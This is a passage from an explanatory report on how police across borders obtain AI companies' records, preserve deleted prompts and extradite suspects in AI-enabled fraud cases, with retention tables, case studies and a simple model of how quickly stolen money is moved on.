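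That protects a critic whose data are in a country willing to refuse. It doesn't help if both governments want to silence the same people, because the treaty permits refusal but doesn't require it. Outside scrutiny is also uncertain. According to Anjum and Abdalla, states failed in January 2026 to agree on how civil society groups could take part in meetings about the Convention. Some proposals would restrict what those groups may say about particular countries, making it harder for them to report abuse.

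### The fraud centres outside these routes

Many of the largest scam compounds are in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. None of the three belongs to the Budapest Convention, and neither do China, India and Russia. All six would have to join the Convention before they could join its Protocol.

| Route | Who can use it | Main fraud centres left out |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Police anywhere, if the company agrees | None by law, but companies may refuse governments they don't trust |
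| e-Evidence | EU countries except Denmark | All those outside the EU |
| CLOUD Act agreements | The United States, the UK and Australia | All those elsewhere, including India, Nigeria and the Philippines |
| Second Additional Protocol | Members of the Budapest Convention that have ratified it | Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, China, India and Russia |
| UN Convention | Nobody yet | All of them; Cambodia, Laos, China and Russia have signed |

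Police can still learn a lot about an offender in one of these countries without that country's help. Someone in a Cambodian compound who contacts victims through an American messaging service leaves records with an American company. A British or German investigator can get some of those records from the company within days or weeks.

These routes don't help with evidence that only the offender's country can reach, such as the laptop in the compound, the testimony of people who work there or the records of a local bank. They also don't help a detective in India or Nigeria who has local victims and needs data from an American company. The company may voluntarily disclose subscriber and traffic data, but the detective still needs MLA to get content.

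## Can police get an AI company's records before they are deleted?

Police can often get an AI company's records, but if the offender deleted the conversation, police may have less than 30 days to stop the company from erasing it. Mutual legal assistance (MLA) alone is far too slow for this, but a preservation request can arrive in time if police already know which company and account to name.

### What the records can prove

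In the invented case, the AI company in D could hold several kinds of record about the person who cloned the finance director's voice:

| Record | What it can help prove | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Who opened the account or paid for it | The name may be false and the card stolen |
| Connection logs | When someone used the account, and roughly where from | A VPN can hide the location |
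| Prompts and uploaded files | What the user was trying to do | They don't show who was typing |
| Outputs | That the account produced the script or audio used on the clerk | The offender may have edited them since |
| Safety flags | That the company's software found a request suspicious | The software can be wrong |

Prompts are the best evidence of intent. A user who uploads a recording of a finance director and asks for a script to discourage a clerk from checking is unlikely to have an innocent explanation. Connection logs are more useful for finding the user. EU police requested them more than any other type of data in 2024, according to Europol and Eurojust.

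Some companies collect more than this. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) also lists device identifiers and the steps the model took to complete a task. If an offender had an AI agent break into a network, a record of those steps could show the intrusion almost command by command. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026) reported that Anthropic's consumer privacy policy has covered biometric identity checks since July 2026. Such checks make it harder to use a false name.

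Offenders may also reach a model through another company's app. The AI company may then know only the app's developer, so police would need the developer's records to find the user.

### How long companies keep prompts

The retention periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and developer documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and Google's privacy notice and *Abuse monitoring*. An API is a connection that lets a customer's own software use a model.

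| Service | Ordinary prompts and outputs | Deleted or temporary chats | Longer storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | For security or legal reasons |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Does not apply | For legal reasons or to prevent harm |
| Claude, consumer accounts | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Flagged chats up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 |
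| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Does not apply | Flagged prompts up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 |
| Gemini app | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | 72 hours for temporary chats | Chats reviewed by staff, up to 3 years |
| Gemini API | 55 days | Does not apply | For some features |

Police therefore have plenty of time if the offender leaves the conversation in the account, but they may have only three days for Gemini's temporary chats.

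Safety flags can give police much more time. If Anthropic's software flags the prompt asking for the script, the company may keep it for two years, so even a slow MLA request could arrive in time. But a prompt asking for an urgent payment message in a friendly tone looks like ordinary office work, so the software may not flag it. The Gemini chats that Google keeps for three years are less useful for identifying anyone, because Google disconnects them from the user's account.

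### Business customers with no stored prompts

Some business customers have agreements that stop the AI company from storing their prompts or outputs after it answers a request. OpenAI and Anthropic offer this "zero data retention", and OpenAI has to approve each customer. An ordinary fraudster is unlikely to get approval, but could steal the credentials of a business that has it.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required data from its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, even for customers with zero retention on other models, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). The company says it does this because some attacks, such as state-sponsored espionage, become visible only across many requests. When customers use these models through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the stored data stay in that service, so police who send a preservation request only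 to Anthropic could miss them.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a different approach, in which automated checks look for misuse across many requests while the customer keeps the content or the key to it. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. This protects a hospital's or law firm's files from them, but it means that police have to get the prompts from the customer. That works if the customer is an honest business whose employee or app user committed the crime, but if the customer is the offender, the content may be gone before police ask for it.

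OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for review even under zero retention.

### A prompt deleted after 30 days

Suppose D is the United States and the AI company follows OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT. On day 0 the offender uses the service to prepare the fraud, then deletes the conversation. The call to the clerk comes on day 19, and the firm reports the fraud on the morning of day 20. The AI company may erase the conversation at any time up to day 30, so the police have ten days at most.

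The policy that OpenAI (2026) applies to government requests provides for preservation for up to 90 days, with another 90 if the authority asks for an extension. If the request arrives on day 28, the dates work out like this:

| What the police do | How long the conversation survives | Is it there if the warrant arrives in month ten? |
|---|---|---|
| Send only an MLA request | Day 30 at the latest | No |
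| Also send a preservation request | Day 118 | No |
| Extend it once | Day 208 | No |
| Extend it a second time, if the company agrees | Day 298 | Yes, if the warrant arrives by then |

The evidence survives only if the preservation request arrives before the company erases it. Even then, a single extension would not preserve it long enough for a warrant in month ten. OpenAI's policy mentions only one extension. American law provides for an extension when an authority renews its request, but it is unclear how many times the authority may renew.

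The records need to be preserved only until the company receives the warrant, which happens before the FBI filters the data and OIA sends it abroad. If an MLA request takes ten months in all, the warrant might reach the company in month seven, so one extension of the preservation period could be just long enough or just too short.

Ten days is also very little time to work out where the voice came from. An investigator who knows only that it was synthetic would have to write to every likely company, and none of them could preserve an account they couldn't identify. If the clerk's phone system recorded the call, a company might be able to match the audio to its own output, but only while it still has the records.

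### Who can ask for preservation

A preservation request covers only what the company already has. It doesn't oblige the company to save what the user writes afterwards.

American law requires companies to comply when an American authority asks. OpenAI's policy is addressed to law enforcement and government agencies in general, so police in A can try its online portal themselves. The defrauded firm can't use this process, because the policy excludes users and people involved in civil lawsuits. It can help by giving police the recording and any messages on the first day.

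If the company doesn't accept a foreign request, A can use the Budapest Convention's 24-hour contact points, provided A is a member. The Convention requires preservation for at least 60 days. Once an MLA request for the data arrives, the data must stay preserved until the receiving country decides on it. This suits a slow request much better than a fixed 90 days, though American officials still have to make sure the company's hold doesn't run out.

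The EU has a similar rule. A judge or prosecutor can send a company a European Preservation Order. According to Bird & Bird's *e–Evidence Regulation*, the order lasts 60 days, and the judge or prosecutor can extend it by 30. If the authority confirms within that time that it has requested the data, including through MLA, the company must keep the data for as long as the request takes.

A request for records could also alert the user. OpenAI tells users before it discloses their data unless the law forbids it, and may also tell them about a preservation request. A warned user can't erase the preserved copy, but could destroy a laptop or move money. Police in A should find out how the company handles notice before they send any request.

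### Does e-Evidence cover a chatbot?

An AI company must obey a European order only if it counts as a "service provider" under the e-Evidence Regulation. Chatbots are not email or telephone services, so the argument is mostly about whether they belong to a broader category of online services that store or otherwise process data for their users. Reed Smith's *The e-Evidence Regulation* paraphrases the rule as covering such services "as long as the storage of data is an essential part of the service".

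Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) lists AI chatbots among the services covered. There is a good case for including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as most people use them, because they save conversations for years if the user wants, keep uploaded files and let the user return to old work. A company could argue that people use a chatbot to get answers and that the saved history is only a convenience. Orrick calls the definition unclear and says each service needs its own assessment.

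The argument is weaker for an API that returns an answer and stores nothing for the customer. The company may keep abuse logs for 30 days, but it keeps them for its own purposes. Other parts of the same API look more like cloud storage. OpenAI's developer documentation says that files and conversations are stored until the customer deletes them. A voice-cloning service that stores its customers' cloned voices would also have trouble arguing that storage is incidental.

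Consumer chatbots are therefore probably covered and a bare API probably isn't, but a court could decide otherwise. If a service is covered, the company must secure the data as soon as it receives an order, according to a paper from the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag). It must do so even if it has to wait for other authorities before handing the data over. If the service isn't covered, the prosecutor has to use one of the older routes while the company's normal deletion continues.

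### Prompts under American law

The main American law on stored messages, the Stored Communications Act, dates from 1986 and doesn't mention AI. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that the Act covers prompts and responses in the same way as emails. Pfefferkorn points out that courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though only a computer is at the other end. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the law on access to these records as unsettled.

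If Pfefferkorn is right, the Act helps police in A by making an American authority's preservation request binding on the AI company, but hinders them by applying the bar on giving content to foreign governments. OpenAI already requires a warrant or its equivalent for content, though the company may answer some foreign orders directly where American law allows.

Police must write to the OpenAI company that serves the place where the user lives. The Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, while the American company serves most others. If E is in Southeast Asia, the request goes to the American company, even if the victim and the police are in Europe.

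### How often police ask

Police still make few requests to AI companies, but the number is growing quickly. The table draws on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and earlier OpenAI reports, and on Anthropic's reports for the first and second halves of 2025. Non-content requests are for records such as names and email addresses.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
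|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January to June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Total requests to OpenAI rose elevenfold in 18 months, from 71 to 794, but remained far below the roughly 300,000 EU requests that eight older internet companies received in 2024. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests.

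Anthropic also received seven preservation requests in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts. The low number could mean few investigations lead to Claude, or that investigators don't yet think to ask. Europol and Eurojust's survey suggests that awareness is growing. Only about 16 officers (8 per cent) named AI platforms among the most relevant services for 2024, but none did for 2023.

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data became public in October 2025. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes how an undercover agent was chatting with the unidentified administrator of several child abuse sites, who mentioned his ChatGPT prompts and some of the responses. The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify the account that had entered one of those prompts and received two specific, lengthy responses, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet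 of data. In a later case, the FBI used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

Searching by prompt could help in the invented case if the police have the exact wording of a scam message but no name. But a common phrase would match many innocent people. A request for everyone who asked for "an urgent payment reminder", for example, would expose thousands of office workers to find one fraudster. Pfefferkorn considers the 2025 warrant properly limited because the responses were so distinctive, but warns that later warrants may not be.

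### Open-weight models and stolen accounts

If the offender ran an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on a personal computer, no AI company has the prompts. The site that offered the model may have a log of downloads, but a popular model is downloaded by many people, nearly all of them innocent. The best evidence is then on the offender's computer in E, which may contain the model, the scripts and the audio files, and A needs E's police to seize that computer.

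Many offenders don't have a computer powerful enough to run a large model, so they have to rent one from a cloud company. The company has an account, a payment record and connection logs, and perhaps the contents of the rented machine. Cloud services fall more clearly under e-Evidence than chatbots do, so this evidence can be easier for European police to get. But the company may wipe the machine as soon as the customer stops renting it. The fraud also leaves bank, phone and messaging records, whichever model the offender used.

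When a criminal uses a stolen account, the AI company has all its usual records, but they name the account's owner, who is also a victim. Connection logs may show a device or country that the owner never used. Police who look only at the subscriber details could ask a foreign force to search an innocent person's home.

The account's real owner can also be the quickest source of evidence. If the owner can still log in, they can show police the thief's conversations without any order or MLA request, unless the thief has deleted them. Police still need the company's connection logs to find the thief, so they should send a preservation request before the owner changes anything in the account.

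## How long does extradition take?

Extraditing a fraud suspect usually takes between several months and a year from the arrest, judging by cases with public dates. Suspects who agree to go can leave within days, while those who fight the request may delay extradition for three years or more. Few governments outside the European Union publish averages, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases. Governments tend to announce successful extraditions, so failed requests are often missing from this evidence.

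### From charge to surrender

In the invented case, suppose the login records from D have led police to a man in E. A's attempt to bring him to trial then goes roughly like this:

1. Prosecutors in A charge him, often in secret so that he doesn't flee or destroy evidence.
2. Police find out where he is. If they don't know, A can ask INTERPOL for a red notice, which asks police in other countries to find him and hold him for extradition.
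3. A asks E for a provisional arrest, which needs only a summary of the case.
4. A sends the full request, with the charges, the relevant law and an account of the evidence, translated if necessary. The treaty between the UK and the United States allows 60 days for this after a provisional arrest.
5. A court in E decides whether the request meets the conditions of the treaty and of E's own law.
6. The suspect can appeal, sometimes to more than one court.
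7. A minister, or E's government as a whole, decides whether to hand him over. In some countries this comes before the appeals.
8. Officers from A collect him and fly him back.

The court in E doesn't decide whether he is guilty, and it may not look at the evidence at all. British judges, for example, don't assess the evidence behind an American request, though American judges require probable cause before they approve a British one.

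Treaties usually set a deadline for A's papers but not for E's courts, so the hearing and appeals can take most of the time. In Spain, police arrested James Cox Chambers Jr., an American heir, on 10 July 2026 at the request of the United States (El Español's *España mantiene en prisión a 'Fergie' Chambers*, 2026). The case concerned terrorist financing, not fraud, but it went to the National Court, which handles all of Spain's extraditions. The court held its hearing four months later, on 13 November (ABC Color's *La Justicia española estudia la entrega del filántropo Chambers Jr*, 2026). His lawyers said the translation of the request contained 12 substantial alterations that could affect how Spanish law classified the offences (Público's *La Audiencia Nacional examina la extradición de Chambers*, 2026). A week after the hearing, the court released him because of translation errors, but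 took his passport and barred him from leaving Spain (El Español's *España pone en libertad al hijo de la décima fortuna de EEUU*, 2026).

American courts can be slow too. British prosecutors want to try the influencer Andrew Tate on charges including rape and human trafficking. By 7 October, he had spent 81 days in custody in Miami without a final hearing, according to IBTimes UK's *Andrew Tate Extradition Explained* (2026).

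A suspect can skip most of the process by consenting. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, agreed to go to the United States and arrived nine days after police in the Bahamas arrested him in December 2022.

### When a court can refuse

A court can refuse an extradition request if another court has already tried the suspect for the same conduct, if the time limit for prosecuting has passed, if he would face torture or a grossly unfair trial, or if the real purpose is to punish him for his politics. When the problem is the likely sentence, the two countries can often solve it by agreeing on a condition. El Español reported that Spain's National Court made one young man's extradition to Morocco conditional on his not getting a life sentence.

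Suspected hackers in Britain have also avoided extradition with arguments about their health and where the trial should take place. Lauri Love, whom the United States accused of breaking into several government agencies' computers, won in the High Court in 2018, more than four years after his arrest. The judges found that extradition would be oppressive because of his health. They also applied the "forum bar", a British rule that lets a court refuse extradition if much of the crime happened in the UK and a trial there would better serve justice. This rule could help many people accused of AI-enabled crime, because they typically do everything from home. It helps less if nearly all the victims and witnesses are in the country requesting extradition.

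### Applying dual criminality to sexual deepfakes

Cloned-voice fraud easily meets the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Fake sexual images of adults meet it less easily because countries punish different acts. In 2025 the UK Parliament made it an offence in England and Wales to create such an image without the person's consent, even if the maker never shows it to anyone. The American Take It Down Act, passed the same year, covers publishing such an image or threatening to publish it, but not merely making it.

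Suppose a man in London makes a fake nude of a colleague and then moves to New York:

| What he did with the image | English law | US federal law | Could the UK extradite him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept it to himself | A crime, with a maximum sentence of less than a year | Not a crime | Almost certainly not |
| Published it to humiliate her | A crime, with up to two years in prison | A crime, with up to two years in prison | Probably |

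The first request would fail on the length of the sentence alone, because the treaty between the two countries covers only offences that both punish with at least a year in prison. It would still fail if New York made it a crime to create these images. A government that wants a new AI offence to be extraditable therefore has to set a long enough maximum sentence and persuade other countries to pass a similar law.

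An EU directive will narrow the differences in Europe. By June 2027 member states must criminalise making a sexual deepfake and then publishing it, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive doesn't require them to punish making one without publishing it.

### The European Arrest Warrant

The fastest system for contested cases is the European Arrest Warrant, which replaced extradition between EU countries in 2004. A judicial authority in one country fills in a standard form, and a court in another decides whether to hand over the suspect, with no minister involved. If the suspect consents, the court should decide within 10 days. Otherwise it has 60 days from the arrest and can extend that by 30. The handover should follow within 10 days of the final decision.

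Courts keep fairly close to these limits. In the European Commission's statistics for 2021 and 2022, the procedure took about three weeks on average if the suspect consented and just under two months if not. These averages cover people police had already found.

The European Arrest Warrant saves some time by removing the minister's role and several grounds for refusal. A country generally can't refuse just because the suspect is its own citizen. Courts also don't check dual criminality for 32 categories of offence, including fraud, computer crime and the sexual exploitation of children, if the maximum sentence in the issuing country is at least three years. A member state that treats wholly synthetic images of child abuse as a serious crime can therefore use the warrant even where the other state's law is narrower.

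The system depends on each country trusting the others' courts and prisons, but a court can still refuse to hand someone over if they face a real risk of inhuman prison conditions or an unfair trial. The UK's post-Brexit agreement with the EU keeps similar deadlines, but several member states, including Germany, no longer surrender their own citizens to the UK.

### The $129 million case

On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three men, Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. Prosecutors allege that the men and their associates used AI to imitate the voices, and sometimes the faces, of chief executives on calls with employees. The callers allegedly told the employees about a confidential deal and sent them to a lawyer at a well-known firm, whom the group also impersonated. Soall allegedly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script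 titled "Lawyer Call". Prosecutors put the losses at more than $129 million.

The scheme allegedly ran from July 2024 to February 2026 (ABC News, *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs*, 2026) and targeted thousands of companies (Associated Press, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys*, 2026). The money went to accounts in nine countries: five EU members (Austria, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain), China, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States (Li, *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme*, 2026). The group then allegedly converted it into cryptocurrency.

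Spanish police arrested Soall on 17 June and Hazan on 5 August, and British police arrested Sheetrit on 7 September, according to the prosecutors' statement cited in Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). When the Justice Department announced the charges, it said its extradition requests for all three were pending, according to Greig's *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (2026). By early December, there were no reports that any of them had been extradited. The charges are allegations that no court has tried.

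Dual criminality should not be a problem, because the men are charged with wire fraud, aggravated identity theft, money laundering and conspiracy, none of which depends on the use of AI. Soall's nationality might give his lawyers more to argue about, because he is in Spain and The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis charged in international AI fraud, money laundering scheme* describes him as Spanish and British.

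Even a quick extradition would remove only part of the delay. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes how a New York investment firm stopped a $2.85 million transfer in October 2024, after an employee had authorised it. The first arrest came 20 months later, and the scheme allegedly continued for 16 of those months. Prosecutors haven't said when they identified the three men, so it is unclear how much of the time went into tracing them and how much into preparing the case.

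### Fraud suspects from the same two countries

An older fraud case involving Spain and the UK is the best guide to what happens next. American prosecutors accused six men of writing to elderly people about inheritances that didn't exist and collecting fees from them. Police in Madrid and London arrested five of them in April 2022. The first to be extradited, Emmanuel Samuel, appeared in a Miami court in February 2023, while the other four were still in extradition proceedings, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nigerian National Extradited from the United Kingdom to Face Fraud Charges*. The sixth man was still at large then. The last of the five arrived in April 2023, about a year after the arrests (U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Nigerian Nationals Extradited from the United Kingdom and Spain*).

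If the new case moved at the same pace, Soall and Hazan would reach New York in the summer of 2027 and Sheetrit in the early autumn. But this estimate is based on only five suspects in one case, and men who allegedly laundered hundreds of millions of dollars may be able to afford longer appeals.

The delay also hurts the suspects. All five men in the older case stayed in custody throughout, so the last to arrive had spent a year in prison before an American court considered whether they were guilty. Samuel waited ten months to reach Miami and pleaded guilty about five weeks after his first appearance there.

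### Abu Trica

Ghana was faster in the case of Frederick Kumi, a social media personality known as Abu Trica. American prosecutors accuse him of helping to lead a group that took more than $8 million from over 80 elderly Americans through romance fraud between April 2023 and November 2025. They say he used AI-driven video to pose as invented women when talking to victims. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ghanaian National Extradited to U.S*, police in Ghana arrested him on 11 December 2025 and Ghana surrendered him on 9 July 2026, just under seven months later.

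How the case ended in Ghana is disputed. Kumi's lawyer, Oliver Barker-Vormawor, said he went to court that day to stop the extradition and learned shortly afterwards that his client had already left on a commercial flight, according to Times of Suriname's *Ghanaian influencer extradited to US over $8m scam targeting elderly Americans*. He accuses the government of avoiding judicial oversight. NewsGhana's *Abu Trica Extradited As Stay Bid Pending* also reported that a request for a stay was pending. If so, the government saved some time by extraditing him before the court ruled, and a ruling now would come too late because a Ghanaian court has no power to bring him back from Ohio.

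Kumi has pleaded not guilty. If he does not reach a plea agreement by 15 December 2026, his trial will start on 8 February 2027, according to GHANA MMA's *Ghanaian Socialite Abu Trica Given December Deadline to Strike Deal* (2026). A jury would then hear the case almost four years after the alleged fraud began.

| Suspects | Where they were arrested | Arrest | Surrender to the United States | Time since arrest |
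|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumi | Ghana | 11 December 2025 | 9 July 2026 | 7 months |
| Five men in the inheritance case | Spain and the UK | April 2022 | February to April 2023 | 10 to 12 months |
| Soall | Spain | 17 June 2026 | Pending | Over 5 months so far |
| Hazan | Spain | 5 August 2026 | Pending | 4 months so far |
| Sheetrit | UK | 7 September 2026 | Pending | Almost 3 months so far |

Ghana also benefits from cooperating with the United States. A month before Kumi's flight, U.S. marshals handed over to Ghana a former official whom a court there had convicted of stealing and misappropriating more than $6 million (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). Governments have more reason to act on a foreign request if they expect to make one themselves.

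### Citizens a state won't surrender

Many countries, including China, Russia, Brazil and France, generally don't extradite their own citizens outside special arrangements such as the European Arrest Warrant. The Budapest Convention and the UN Convention both require a country that refuses for this reason to pass the case to its own prosecutors if the other country asks. Those prosecutors then decide how hard to pursue it.

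Israel extradites its own citizens, but those who lived in Israel at the time of the crime can normally serve any sentence there. In March 2025 it handed over Rostislav Panev, a Russian-Israeli citizen accused of developing software for the LockBit ransomware gang, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Secures Extradition of More Than a Dozen Fugitives* (2025).

Israel also surrendered Alexander Blok, another Israeli-Russian citizen, over the alleged August 2022 theft of $2.8 million in cryptocurrency (The Jerusalem Post's *Israel extradites suspect to US over alleged USD 2.8m crypto theft*). After the courts approved his extradition, the justice minister still had to sign an order, and the Supreme Court extended the validity of its ruling to give officials time to arrange the transfer (The Yeshiva World's *EXTRADITION ORDER SIGNED*).

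If E protects the suspect, or relies on him as North Korea relies on its hackers, a request from A is probably pointless. A's best hope is that he travels to a country that will arrest him. A may wait years for that, and it may never happen. A therefore has another reason to keep the charges secret, since a suspect who knows about them can avoid those countries.

### Who gets the head of a scam centre

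More than one country may want to try the same person. China and the United States can both claim the right to try the people who run scam centres in Southeast Asia, because the centres have victims in both countries and many of the bosses were born in China.

Thai police arrested She Zhijiang in Bangkok in August 2022 at China's request. He had developed Shwe Kokko, a town in Myanmar known for its scam centres, and had become a Cambodian citizen. He fought extradition for 39 months. A Thai appeal court ruled against him in November 2025, and Thailand sent him to China two days later.

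Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, was transferred much faster. American prosecutors announced charges against him in October 2025, accusing him of running forced-labour scam compounds, and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin as alleged proceeds. His company denied wrongdoing. Cambodia revoked his citizenship in December, arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China within about a day. American prosecutors control the bitcoin, but they have little prospect of trying him because the United States has no extradition treaty with Cambodia or China.

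Formal requests from different countries can compete in open court, as happened with Alexander Vinnik, a Russian accused of laundering money through a cryptocurrency exchange. Greek police arrested him in July 2017 at the request of the United States, and France and Russia then requested his extradition. Greece sent him to France first, in January 2020, and he did not reach the United States until August 2022, five years after his arrest. A treaty may require the country holding a suspect to consider how serious each crime was, where it happened and which country asked first, but the choice is often political.

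### Deportation instead of extradition

A country can expel a foreign suspect under its immigration law instead of extraditing them. In June 2020, police in Dubai arrested Ramon Abbas, a Nigerian fraudster known as Hushpuppi. The United Arab Emirates expelled him, and he was in American custody about three weeks after his arrest. He pleaded guilty to money laundering and was sentenced to more than 11 years in prison.

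Deportation is quick because it skips the questions an extradition court would ask, such as whether the suspect will get a fair trial. It is a reasonable way to remove someone who has no right to stay and faces no danger in the country receiving them. But a government can use it just as easily to hand over a dissident, who may have only hours to find a lawyer.

### Arresting suspects where they are

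If A can't get the suspect, or doesn't want to wait, it can give its evidence to E and ask E to prosecute him. This avoids extradition and the argument over nationality. It is often the only realistic option for the ordinary staff of a fraud operation, because no country would extradite hundreds of call-centre workers one by one.

The FBI works this way with India, where many call centres that defraud Americans are based. It counted about 175 arrests from joint operations with Indian police in 2025. By comparison, the Justice Department's list of people extradited to the United States in March 2025, which may be incomplete, names 14 suspects, only four of whom faced fraud or hacking charges.

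INTERPOL's Operation First Light 2026 was much bigger. Police in 97 countries and territories arrested 5,811 people between 15 January and 30 April, according to INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026). The countries issued only 99 notices and diffusions during the operation, about one for every 59 arrests, so local police could probably arrest most of the suspects without a foreign request. In Eswatini, for example, police arrested 82 people over a scheme whose members posed as Brazilian federal police on video calls from a replica police station. Palau deported 22 people who had run scams from hotels.

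INTERPOL doesn't report how many of the 5,811 people arrested were later charged or convicted, and some may have been trafficked workers. The operation also covered phone, email and social media fraud in general, so it's unclear how many of the cases involved AI.

A local trial still needs evidence from abroad. If E tries the man who cloned the finance director's voice, its prosecutor needs the clerk's testimony from A, the bank's records from B and the prompts from D. E must send the mutual legal assistance requests, and its officials may have less interest in the case than A's. Countries can divide the work instead. After one operation against cryptocurrency scam networks led to more than 270 arrests, an American official promised that organisers would face "justice in American courts and in courts around the world", according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Crypto scam networks targeting Americans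 dismantled in global sting, 270+ arrested*.

### Misuse of INTERPOL notices

A red notice is a request for help from police in other countries, not an international arrest warrant. Each country decides under its own law what legal effect a notice has, and in the United States police can't arrest someone based on a notice alone. A country can also send a diffusion, a less formal request for the same kind of help that goes directly to other police forces.

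Some governments use these alerts against critics and refugees. Fraud is a convenient accusation because it doesn't look political and is a crime everywhere. Russia repeatedly tried to have Bill Browder, a British investor who campaigns against its government, arrested on tax fraud charges, but INTERPOL refused to help.

INTERPOL's constitution forbids it to take part in political, military, religious or racial matters. A task force at its headquarters checks requests for red notices before they go out, and also reviews diffusions. People who think a notice is improper can complain to the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files, an independent body that can order the notice deleted. But staff can't easily spot a false fraud case, because the requesting country writes the summary they check.

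INTERPOL may also cancel a red notice too late to prevent a long detention. In July 2021 Morocco arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur activist, on a red notice that China had obtained by accusing him of terrorism. INTERPOL cancelled the notice within weeks, but by then China had requested his extradition, and Morocco held him until February 2025.

China's Ministry of Public Security also funds Operation First Light, which gives the other 96 participants good reason to check each request on its merits, even when it arrives as part of a joint operation against fraud. The funding doesn't make the fraud arrests improper, and many of the victims are Chinese. The Commission normally has nine months to decide on a deletion request, so someone arrested on a false notice has to rely on the local court first.

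## What do offenders gain from the delay?

How much stolen money offenders keep depends largely on how many hours pass before it is frozen. Delay in the months after a freeze rarely changes that amount, but it gives offenders time to defraud other people and makes it less likely that police will arrest them.

### From payment to surrender

This is how the times from the earlier sections fit together for the engineering firm in A, if the clerk pays at three in the afternoon and the firm discovers the fraud at nine the next morning:

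| What happens | Time since the payment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The mule sends the money on | Hours to days | Varies from mule to mule |
| The firm discovers the fraud | 18 hours | Assumed |
| The bank in B freezes what is left | 1 to 3 days | Recalls that worked |
| The AI company may erase the deleted prompts | 11 days | The 30-day deletion example |
| The AI company hands over login records | A few weeks | Direct orders |
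| The script and audio file reach A through MLA | About 10 months | The 2013 American estimate |
| Police in E arrest the suspect | 20 months | The $129 million case |
| E surrenders him | 27 to 32 months | Extraditions from Ghana, Spain and the UK |

The arrest is the least certain entry because it comes from a single case, and many investigations never lead to an arrest. If A's court held the trial seven months after the suspect's surrender, as an American court plans to do with Abu Trica, the clerk would testify about three years after the call.

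### How quickly the money drains away

A simple model with invented numbers shows which of these delays cost the firm money. Suppose half the money remaining in the mule's account leaves every six hours, so the share left after t hours is (1/2)^(t/6).

| Time of the freeze | Share saved | Saved from a $1 million payment |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 50% | $500,000 |
| 12 hours | 25% | $250,000 |
| 18 hours | 12.5% | $125,000 |
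| 24 hours | 6.25% | $62,500 |
| 48 hours | 0.4% | $3,900 |

In this model, seven-eighths of the money is gone before the firm knows about the fraud. Even if the bank froze the account as soon as the firm reported the fraud, it would save only $125,000. If the clerk had phoned the real finance director an hour after paying, 89 per cent of the money would still have been in the account.

Real mules often empty the account in one go, at an unpredictable time, instead of sending the money on steadily. The same arithmetic works if mules empty half of the accounts that are still full every six hours. A freeze at 24 hours then saves all the money in one case out of 16 and none in the other 15.

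The six-hour figure is only an assumption, and money can leave much more slowly. In the Timor-Leste case, 92 per cent of the money was still in the account after six days. If half the money left every two days instead, a freeze at 24 hours would save 71 per cent and a freeze at 12 hours would save 84 per cent, so acting 12 hours sooner would matter much less.

In the model, halving a ten-month wait for MLA saves none of the money, because less than a trillionth of it is left after ten days. Faster MLA can still protect money that a bank has already frozen, which B may release if A's evidence takes too long.

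### What faster MLA does change

Faster MLA can save evidence. In the deletion example, if police extended the preservation request once, the company would still have the offender's conversation if the warrant arrived in month five, but not if it arrived in month ten.

It also helps police identify the offender sooner. Every month saved in obtaining the records from C or D can bring the arrest and surrender forward by a month.

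Getting evidence faster may most benefit people the offender hasn't yet defrauded. In the $129 million case, the alleged losses averaged more than $6 million a month. If evidence and the resulting arrests had both come five months sooner, other companies might have kept about $30 million. This assumes that losses were spread evenly, that the investigation was waiting for evidence and that nobody would have taken over the scheme. On the same assumptions, arresting Abu Trica five months earlier might have spared about a dozen elderly victims.

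### Does late punishment deter?

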